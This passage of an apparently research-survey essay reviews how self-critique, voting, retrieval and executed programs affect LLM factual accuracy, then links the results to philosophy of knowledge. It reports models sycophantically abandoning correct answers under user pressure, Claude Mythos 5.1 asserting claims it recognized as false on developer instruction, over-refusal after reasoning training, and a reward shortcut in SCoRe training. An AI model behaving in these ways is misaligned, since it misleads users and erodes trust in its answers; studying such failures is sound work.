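Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models one outdated document per question and counted a failure only if the model had answered correctly without the document. When not told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model 37%, in samples of just over 50 answers each. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

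Despite its greater knowledge, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document. Across four open models, up-to-date documents led to the current answer in 97–100% of trials. The models therefore used evidence well but often failed to recognize when it was out of date.

Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date on which the models had to answer. The models barely adjusted until the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B then switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Ranking search results partly by date reduced failures by 4.6–10 points when the dates were accurate, but newer pages are not always the ones that apply.

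Models can also keep a wrong answer when given good evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, confidently restated a model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation, alongside passages that contained the right one. Three of the four models still answered correctly 93–95% of the time. The accuracy of the fourth, Nemotron, fell from 73% to 57%, mostly because it repeated its old answer.

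When two of the models had to search for evidence themselves, they opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of attempts, even though Pagadala and colleagues had placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts. The search tests used only about 25 questions per model, so these figures are rough.

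In a separate comparison on 100 questions, the right documents appeared 8.6 points more often when the search tool returned 20 results instead of five, but the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed.

### Programs as a check on a vote

Ma and Zhang compared additional reasoning with program execution as ways to check a majority vote. They tested three models (an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) on 150 problems from five mathematics competitions. The baseline was a majority vote among 16 answers, which was right in 78.4% of cases. At least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7% of cases.

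The same model then made eight more attempts. In one version it reasoned through the problem again, and in the other it wrote Python programs to compute the answer, which software then ran. The new answer replaced the one chosen by the vote only if enough of the eight attempts agreed on it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Attempts that had to agree | More reasoning | Executed programs |
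|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.52 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.70 |

At the loosest threshold, programs rescued 2.81 answers per 100 cases and lost 0.67. Requiring six matching results eliminated the losses and reduced the rescues only slightly, to 2.59. The strictest rule caused no losses partly because it changed the vote on only eight different problems.

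More reasoning had little effect because it seldom produced a new consensus. When the vote was wrong, the eight new attempts disagreed with each other in 60% of cases, agreed on the vote's wrong answer in 31%, and agreed on a different answer in only 4.5%. Programs agreed on a different answer in 20% of cases and on the vote's wrong answer in 11%.

The gain could come from writing the program, which is a different way of solving the problem, rather than from running it. Ma and Zhang tested this in a smaller experiment with gpt-oss-20b. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model instead predicted what each of the same programs would print, no votes changed. This suggests that the actual output mattered, although running the programs changed votes on only five different problems.

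A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, for example by counting ordered pairs when the question asks for unordered ones. Checking that several programs agree won't catch this mistake if the model misreads the question the same way each time.

Ma and Zhang also tried taking the eight extra answers from a different model. The DeepSeek model gained 14 points at the loosest threshold when the extra answers came from Qwen3-30B. However, a vote among Qwen's eight answers alone scored slightly higher than the combination, so the 16 answers from DeepSeek, the weaker model, added nothing.

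### Users who only object

Asking a model "Are you sure?" prompts it to reconsider without giving it any evidence. The model may then change its answer to fit the user's apparent doubt, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four writing tasks and traced it partly to training on human preferences. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched their views, and sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a correct one.

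Later evidence also points to training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of development. Versions from before assistant training largely did not drop an answer when a user objected, while every version from after it did.

In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban and others challenged models' answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "My teacher told me this answer is wrong." The models changed their answers and became less accurate. The researchers excluded tests on which a model scored less than five points above chance, so the results apply to subjects on which the model has some knowledge.

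Tran's experiment separates the effect of an objection from the effect of the information in it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages. The conversation before that message was the same in every case.

| User's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
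| Politely asks again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Objects without giving an alternative | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |

When the user objected without offering an alternative, the model dropped 60% of its right answers, while 85% of its wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have changed to different wrong ones, so the model did not necessarily change its wrong answers less often than its right ones. Ten right answers were marked wrong after the user stated the right answer, but most of these appear to be scoring errors. When the user's other messages named an answer, the model largely moved toward it, whether it was true or false.

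Who objects may matter less than the answer itself. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer repeated in the prompt without attribution swayed models in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. Models that abandoned a right answer gave the new wrong one a high probability, so measuring their confidence afterwards would not reveal the mistake.

Other small models also abandon right answers at a higher rate than they correct wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under various kinds of pressure. When they began with a wrong answer, they stayed wrong 87.5% and 86.0% of the time. The rate of abandoning right answers varies widely between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three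 models faced objections without content on questions they answered reliably. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 0.8% of these answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 38.6%.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer commercial models. They compared each challenge with the same conversation without the user's challenge, to account for answers that would have changed anyway. On moral questions, models that gave way to an opposing opinion were not generally the ones that gave way to a bare challenge, so a single sycophancy score can hide very different behaviour. For example, GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its answer rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite view but by only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer.

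Six of the models also took an arithmetic test with known answers, and a challenge sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly redid the calculation in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

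User pressure can outweigh evidence in the prompt. Pagadala and colleagues had a user insist on a wrong answer while passages in the prompt contained the right one. Accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron, about two for Gemma and 13 for gpt-oss-120b, though gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

These experiments make giving in to an objection look worse than it would be in some real conversations. The researchers used a scripted objection whether the answer was right or wrong, so the objection carried no information about whether the answer was correct. Real users may object more often to wrong answers, especially on subjects they know well, and their doubt would then be weak evidence of an error. A sensible response would be to check the answer rather than change it automatically.

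### Whether a system with tools is still the same method

When a model corrects a date after finding it on a web page, the correction is not evidence that the model could have found the error alone. Results from models with a search engine or an interpreter therefore provide little evidence about self-critique, unless the test is repeated with only the tool removed. When Gou and colleagues removed search and kept the critique, most of the gain on factual questions disappeared.

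Asking a model to reconsider can help when it leads the model to do work that can produce new information, such as redoing a calculation. A model recalling a fact often has no calculation to redo. In Tran's test, asking again in a new conversation corrected none of Qwen's 81 persistent errors, while plainly stating the right answer corrected 78%.

In experiments by Gou and colleagues, drafting and critiquing an answer improved accuracy even when the system had access to evidence. ChatGPT got 75.1% of the TriviaQA questions right when it answered from memory and then used search to check, compared with 63.7% when it searched from the start. The first draft preserved knowledge that the search results might have displaced.

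Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had models write a fresh answer from the retrieved passages without seeing the draft. These fresh answers were less accurate than revisions for Llama but more accurate for OLMo 3 7B, another open model. Both models did best when a program was trained to choose between the draft and the fresh answer. This scored about two points higher for Llama, and at least four for OLMo, than choosing between the draft and its revision. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. In this trial, outside evidence was therefore more useful for writing a second answer than for revising the first.

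## Observations of current models in use

In most experiments on self-critique, the model checked its answer only when prompted. Developers have trained many current models to do some checking before they reply. Tests of these models measure the combined effect of that checking, better recall of facts, any web search and a learned tendency to answer or decline.

### How checking moved into training

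In 2024, Kumar and others at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, an early method for training a model to correct its own answers. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they asked it to revise its answers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The first stage rewarded correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. Without that restriction, the model could earn the same reward by improving its first answer and never revising. The second stage rewarded both answers, with a bonus for correcting a mistake and a penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

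The trained model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% after revision. It changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30% before training, and corrected about 15% of its wrong answers, up from 10%. Revision therefore improved mainly because the model left more of its right answers unchanged. The model received no hints during the test, but its training had used outside information by comparing its revisions with official answers.

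Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), check their own work without a separate draft or critique prompt. Their training mainly rewards correct final answers to problems that software can grade, and the models learn to write long reasoning that includes checks. In mathematics, these checks remove some errors, but most checks confirm an answer the model has already reached.

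Such training cannot supply a fact that is missing from the model's memory. It can affect whether the model searches its memory further, guesses or declines to answer, sometimes for the worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after reasoning training, using questions about news from 2023, which the training data covered, and from late 2025, which it did not. Ideally, a model would answer the first set and decline the second. Models trained to imitate written reasoning declined 74% of the first set and 77% of the second, and answered almost none correctly. Exact-match scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently, but it can't explain the refusals. Models trained by reinforcement learning declined too few of the questions about late 2025.

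### What another critique prompt adds

There is little direct evidence on adding a critique prompt to a reasoning model. In the trial by Stav and colleagues, the Gemini Pro models gained the least on three of the four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where they still had many errors to correct.

An added prompt can help when the model has not yet worked through the problem, as when a polite challenge led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo its arithmetic. A setting that makes the model think for longer might have the same effect without implying that the answer is wrong. Recalling a fact takes less reasoning, so there is less to redo, and o1 wavered on simple yes/no questions when prompted to revise. These results give little reason to expect a large benefit from asking a current reasoning model to criticise a factual answer from memory, but this is not settled for the newest models.

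### Right, wrong and declined answers

The most recent figures on factual recall come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Models answer from memory and may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

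Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from late 2026, has the highest net score. Artificial Analysis ran it at three levels of thinking effort, which control how much the model reasons before answering. The table also includes its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The figure for wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the net score, and the last column is the remainder. Rounding could shift both columns by about a point.

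| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Fable 5.1, maximum | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 answered two more questions per hundred correctly at maximum effort than at high effort. Wrong answers fell by about one per hundred, as did refusals and partial answers combined, but both of these changes are small enough to come from rounding. On the earlier leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. More thinking at these levels therefore does very little to reduce false answers.

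The comparison leaves out low effort and no thinking, where the difference may be much larger. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering questions about facts the models had stored, recall failures fell by more than half. Some reasoning probably recovers most of the facts that reasoning can recover, so further reasoning adds few more.

Fable 5.2 gave 12 more right answers per hundred than Fable 5.1 and 12 fewer wrong ones, and it declined just as often. This looks more like better knowledge or recall than greater caution. The questions may have changed between the two leaderboards, because the October 2026 revision removed those that had become too easy. But the revision lowered most models' scores, so it can't account for the improvement. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models in November 2025 gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

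These scores are unlikely to reflect memorised test questions, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. Which model wrote each answer is less certain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's safeguards kept some test prompts from reaching the earlier Fable 5, either refusing them or passing them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The results for Fable 5.2 also come from a configuration with a fallback, so some of its errors and refusals may have come from another model.

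A model can have a high net score and still make many false statements. When Fable 5.2 at maximum effort did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest rate, 4%. It must therefore have answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, a third of the share Fable got wrong. It also can't have answered more than about 66% correctly, or its net score would have put it among the top three. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, which illustrates that a model can avoid falsehoods by declining most questions.

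Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so under Kalai and colleagues' scheme a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction would be nine points. Fable's score would then fall from 67 to −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score 32 if it answered half the questions correctly. This calculation applies only to the answers Fable gave, and it might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

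Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often followed app developers' instructions to assert claims it recognized as false, if it judged the harm to be low. Self-critique can't correct these claims by finding the right fact, because the model already has it.

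### With more thinking and with search

Reasoning also helps little when models check claims rather than recall facts. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models labeled how true various claims were. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight, models that used only their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning raised the score by 0.06 on average but slightly lowered it in some cases. Web search helped more, but unevenly, with moderate gains for OpenAI's models.

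Search can also replace refusals with false answers. The media-rating company NewsGuard regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated a falsehood almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to the adoption of live web search, which led chatbots to treat unreliable sites as credible.

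The same figures imply that answers without the falsehood also became more common, rising from roughly half of all responses to 65%, because chatbots now answer questions they used to decline and only some of those answers repeat the falsehood. NewsGuard compared products a year apart, and the models also changed during that year. Testing one model with search switched on and off would separate the effect of search from that of the model changes, but the result would still depend on the subject. Searching for a well-documented date is much safer than searching for a rumour that a network of fake news sites is promoting.

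### Explaining a mistake after hearing the answer

A model's fluent criticism of an error may be weak evidence of its judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, published in October 2026, Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man had written them for extra credit on a biology exam. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence.

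The boy's answer was the most formal. He called happiness a concept with numerous interpretations and ended by doubting whether he was happy. The oldest writer wanted season tickets for ice hockey. The table shows the results when the models saw the texts without any background. Random matching would get a third of them right.

| Model | Texts matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Boy's text matched correctly | Most frequent choice for the boy's text |
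|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 33 of 36 | the boy |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 12 of 17 | the boy |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 20 of 40 | the boy |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8 of 42 | the woman |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 8 of 42 | the woman |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 4 of 42 | the woman |

For the boy's text, voting across the repeated sessions would turn GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% accuracy into a right answer, but Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek would lose the few right answers they gave. Giving each of the six models one vote would produce a three-three tie. Stated confidence wouldn't help much, since over the whole matching experiment only Fable stated higher confidence when it was right, and the difference was slight.

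In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written the texts and asked it to explain its choices. DeepSeek's explanations were the most self-critical: 68 of the 114 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet DeepSeek had been the least accurate and most confident model when shown the texts without background. A model can therefore write a plausible account of a bias that continues to affect its answers in other conversations.

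The study did not test whether the explanations led to better answers. Lee never gave the models a second attempt after revealing the writers, and they kept no memory between sessions. A fair test of correction would need new texts, because a model that had been told who the writers were could match the original three by repeating what it had read.

Telling the models before their first answer that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Fable, which was already close to perfect, matched every text correctly, and the three weakest models showed no detectable change. Unlike a general request to look for errors, this hint gave a specific reason why the obvious guess might be wrong, though it included no facts about the writers.

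The models also did worse when the prompt changed. When they had to estimate the boy's age without a list of writers, Fable was right 26% of the time, and the three weakest models were never right. Telling Fable that the texts came from a community-college biology final cut its matching accuracy from 94% to 69%.

Three texts on one topic in one language can't show how often models misjudge writers. Lee chose texts whose style was misleading about the writer's age, and included no human judges for comparison. If formal prose usually comes from adults, attributing the boy's text to an adult was a reasonable guess, and the model's main fault was its high confidence. Lee reports having lost the signed originals, so nobody else can check them. The results illustrate well that a model can explain a judgment and still get it wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often current models state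 false facts.

### Chatbots and claims in circulation

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested models on claims people were sharing. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing a fact check, and asked again after publication. In August 2026, the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

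Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also gave a street name and a date for the supposed Israeli broadcast, so a detailed answer was not evidence that the model had checked it.

Full Fact's published list of errors has 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Full Fact didn't give the total number of questions or correct answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the list. Most of the errors concerned images and videos, so they are a poor guide to how well models recall facts from memory.

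OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that couldn't open a link would have had to either guess what it showed or say that it couldn't open it. OpenAI and Google both pointed out that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the consumer apps. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when retested. Google did this after hearing from Full Fact, when many of the fact checks would already have been online.

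New evidence appeared on the web between the two rounds of questions, so they aren't a controlled before-and-after trial. After publication, every model that had accepted the aircraft picture corrected itself, and in several other cases models cited the fact check. Two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from a Moon mission was real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly said he was not the mayor. The test measures factual failures in AI products, but not the effect of self-critique, because it didn't compare answers to the same questions with and without a critique prompt while keeping everything else the same.

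Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better idea of which errors another attempt could catch. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and on the sensitive civic questions no model repeated the central false claim. But some answers gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A vote over several answers might help when a chatbot is wrong one day and right the next, but if it gives last year's benefit rate every day, only a current source will reveal the change.

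### How far older results carry over

Controlled trials of critique and voting usually leave out the newest models, so users have to rely partly on results from older or smaller ones. Some of those results are out of date. The blind spot that Tsui measured largely disappeared in reasoning models. The two OpenAI models in Lee's study, released about two years apart, also behaved very differently. GPT-4o never declined to match the writers, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that a writing sample can't reliably reveal age or gender.

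DeepSeek V4 did no better than the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not always better. A correction rate measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of another model's rate, even if both models are from the same year.

Self-critique still improves accuracy only if it fixes more responses than it spoils, which is harder when most of them are already right. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answers 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. If a critique turned a tenth of its other responses into right answers, its accuracy would rise by 2.1 points, but spoiling 2.7% of its right answers would cancel that gain. Many older models spoiled more than that when asked to revise factual answers, but leaderboard scores don't show whether Fable would.

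Limits caused by missing information should also persist in newer models, though they may affect fewer questions. Models with better recall have fewer gaps in their knowledge, and those with better reasoning may catch contradictions that older models missed. But a model still can't learn about yesterday's change in the law by rereading its own answer. The comparison by Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee more varied errors.

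## Whether the methods make answers depend on the truth

An answer can be right by luck. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at noon, when it reads noon, gets the right time, but they would have read the same time an hour later. Accuracy scores measure only whether answers are right, so they do not separate lucky answers from answers that depend on the facts. Philosophers of knowledge have proposed several ways to draw this distinction, and most apply to voting and self-critique with little change.

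### Nozick's two conditions

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that knowing a claim p takes more than believing it and being right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes his two further conditions as variance and adherence:

- Variance: if p were false, the person would not believe it.
- Adherence: if p were true, the person would believe it.

Someone who correctly concludes from tea leaves that the cat is on the mat fails the first condition, because they would have concluded the same if the cat were elsewhere. Someone who believes it is Friday whenever a colleague wears a green shirt fails the second, because the colleague might wear red on a Friday. Most later discussion concerns the first condition, now usually called sensitivity.

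Testing whether a belief is sensitive means imagining the smallest change to the world that would make it false and asking whether the person would still believe it. The comparison has to keep the method of forming the belief the same, as Zhao (2025) explains in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* with an example of Nozick's. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, relatives would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it, but she would be relying on their word instead of her sight. If she could still see him, she would notice that he was ill, so her belief based on sight is sensitive.

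For a language model, the method might be a majority vote among 25 samples. In an invented example, the model is asked, "Is the Milltown library open on Sundays?" Its training text is a year old and lists Sunday opening, and each sample has an 80% chance of answering "yes". The library is still open on Sundays, so "yes" is right. The vote returns "yes" more than 99.9% of the time, which clearly improves adherence.

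Now suppose the council ended Sunday opening last month. The training text, the prompt and the model's probabilities are unchanged, so the vote still returns "yes" more than 99.9% of the time. As with a single sample, the chance of "yes" is the same whether the library is open or closed on Sundays. Voting raises that chance in both cases, so it makes a wrong answer more likely if the library is closed, when a single sample would have correctly answered "no" one time in five.

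The same argument covers every method that uses only the model's own output. If a fact changes after training and the prompt does not mention the change, the probabilities of the model's samples stay the same. So do the probabilities of anything calculated from those samples, including a confidence-weighted vote, a critique or a revision.

A model's answers can depend on the facts. If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, two centuries of laws, maps and encyclopedias would record it, and a model trained on them would probably give that answer. Training creates this dependence, and a majority vote over sampled answers can preserve it. The dependence is much weaker for popular beliefs, because people would repeat the warning that cracking knuckles causes arthritis whether or not it was true. When a popular belief happens to be true, an accuracy test gives the model full credit for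 repeating it, even though the model would probably have given the same answer if the belief were false.

### Safety and average reliability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, partly because it has odd implications. For example, a man can know that he has hands, because he would notice if he lost them, but he can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon who deceives him about everything. Such a victim would also believe he had hands.

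The requirement also seems to rule out ordinary knowledge based on past experience. In a case that Zhao discusses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed and concludes that it is in the basement. Most people would say he knows this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down. The vote about the library is like Ernie's belief, since both are based on a good record and neither depends on what has happened since.

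Ernest Sosa proposed a rival condition, safety, in 1999. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all the nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. Ernie's belief is insensitive, but it is safe if the chute is in good order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few errors in situations that are close but not very close, whereas Timothy Williamson tolerates none.

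Suppose most samples correctly say that the library is open on Sundays. That answer is safe if it could not easily have been false, as when nobody on the council has considered changing the hours. If the council rejected Sunday closing by one vote last month, the answer is still true but unsafe. The samples are identical in both cases, so their level of agreement doesn't show whether the answer is safe.

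Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the general process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. Suppose 95 of every 100 libraries keep their Sunday hours from one year to the next, and the vote always returns last year's hours. It is then right about this year's hours 95% of the time, but its answer about each library would have been the same whether or not that library had changed its hours. A vote can therefore be reliable on average even if none of its answers depend on the facts in question.

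Goldman distinguishes processes that start from other beliefs, such as deduction, from those that do not, such as perception. A process that starts from other beliefs can only be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually gives true results if its inputs are true. Voting and self-critique both start from the model's own answers, so their results are trustworthy only where those answers already are.

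Reliabilism also faces the "generality problem", which is that the process behind any belief can be described in many ways, and its reliability can depend on which description is used. "Voting on library hours" might be right 95% of the time, while "voting on library hours in towns that have just cut their budgets" might be right half the time, and both descriptions can fit the same answer. The problem also affects real measurements, since the error rate Ding found for high-agreement votes on graduate-level science questions may not hold for other subjects.

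### Inherited and live dependence on the facts

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, assesses a language model together with any records, tools and reviewers connected to it for a task, and calls the whole an arrangement. In his account, an output is answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

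A model's answerability to the facts is inherited if people corrected its training text against the facts and training preserved the effects of those corrections. It is live if a new mismatch between an answer and the facts can change the answer, for example through a search result. In one of Reynolds's examples, a calibrated laboratory test and a text-only model both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The model produces it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. Both results may be true, but a change in the sample could alter only the test's result.

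Training makes a model's answers depend on the truth only to a limited extent. Propaganda in the training data can affect a model as lastingly as scientific measurements do, even though its writers adjusted it to suit an audience rather than the facts. Even good corrections stop when training ends. If developers train a model against a program that checks its arithmetic, its later arithmetic improves, but the finished model still cannot give today's sales figure. A user can still correct the model during a chat, but the correction ordinarily lasts only for that conversation.

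Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick. For Nozick, it describes how a single belief relates to a single fact, while for Reynolds it describes a pattern of support that makes some successes more likely than others to survive checks and changed conditions. A model could have strong support of this kind for the capitals of American states and still fail Nozick's first condition for a fact about Milltown's library. The part of Reynolds's account closest to that condition is live answerability, which concerns whether a change in the fact can change the answer.

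### Five requirements for correction

Reynolds argues that an arrangement can correct new errors only if it meets five requirements:

1. Access to the target: changes in the fact can reach the arrangement.
2. Detectability: the arrangement can register a mismatch by consulting some standard.
3. Independence of the check: the check does not merely repeat the original error.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
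5. Uptake: the arrangement can respond in time, and for the better.

It has to meet all five requirements to some degree, and the requirements have to connect. Suppose a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and raises correct alerts, but the staff ignore every one. The first four requirements are met, but nothing gets corrected. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Reynolds does not combine them into a total.

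He does not rate prompting methods this way either. The ratings below apply his definitions to the experimental results on each method. They are for questions about the outside world, except in the last column, which covers a program that calculates an answer from information in the question.

| Requirement | Self-critique | Majority vote | Retrieval | Program execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None after training | None after training | Good if the page is current and contains the fact | Full for the calculation, none for outside facts |
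| Detectability | Contradictions in the draft | Disagreement among samples | Conflict between draft and page | Error messages and unexpected results |
| Independence | Weak | Weak | Fairly strong, unless the page repeats the same error | Strong for the calculation, weak for how the model reads the question |
| Attribution | Specific but often mistaken | Poor for short answers | Good if the page states the answer | Good for faulty code, poor for a misread question |
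| Uptake | Possible, but often harmful | Automatic, in favour of the commonest answer | Uneven | Good if several programs must agree |

For a fact that has changed since training, self-critique and voting fail the first requirement, so their ratings on the other four do not matter. They can detect a contradiction or disagreement in the model's output, which may be a good reason to look the fact up. Reading the model's hidden states does not give access to the new fact either, since they contain only what training and the prompt put there. Hidden states are also hard to read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that common probes gave no reliable signal of truth that carried over to other settings.

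Independence is the easiest requirement to measure. Reynolds proposes counting how often a checker repeats the error when the first answer is wrong, and how often it rejects right answers. By this measure, Gemma 3 27B was a weak but fairly harmless judge of its own trivia answers, because it repeated most of its errors but rejected few right answers. In Ma and Zhang's trial, executed programs were more independent of the vote than fresh reasoning was.

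Of the four methods, only retrieval can pick up a change in an outside fact, but it can fail at any later step. Reynolds calls a check "decorative" if it looks like a source of evidence but provides nothing relevant, as when a search index is out of date or a passage resembles the question without answering it. Models also don't always use the evidence they retrieve. The Llama model tested by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, for example, abandoned a right answer that the top passage confirmed.

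Reynolds has not yet tested the framework on real systems. He proposes a medical experiment with two sets of questions, one about published guidelines and one about a patient's current condition. Retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring instrument mainly with the questions about the patient. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. He concedes that a simpler theory, on which each tool helps by supplying relevant information, predicts the same result. His framework is worth its extra complexity only if it predicts the results of new combinations better than the simpler theory. The conclusion about self-critique and voting is the same under either theory, because neither method adds information about the outside world.

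### Indifference, accuracy and knowledge

Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a more radical criticism in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that language models produce text with indifference to whether it is true, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. On this view, a critique prompt produces more text of the same kind. Reynolds replies that the problem is a missing connection to the facts, and that supplying one can fix it. His explanation predicts which tools should help with which questions, whereas indifference alone would not explain why a search engine improves answers about recent news but not about a patient's temperature.

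However, some errors are better described as indifference to truth, such as the claims that Claude Mythos 5.1 made on app developers' instructions even though it recognised them as false. Access to evidence would not prevent these errors, so truthfulness also depends on what developers and users reward.

Reliabilists can object from the opposite direction, asking why a model that is right 99% of the time about state capitals should need an ongoing connection to each one. Fred Dretske made a similar argument about animals. If an animal inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, he asked, what would it gain from also having a justification for thinking those beliefs reliable? People likewise rely on printed encyclopedias, which can't correct themselves.

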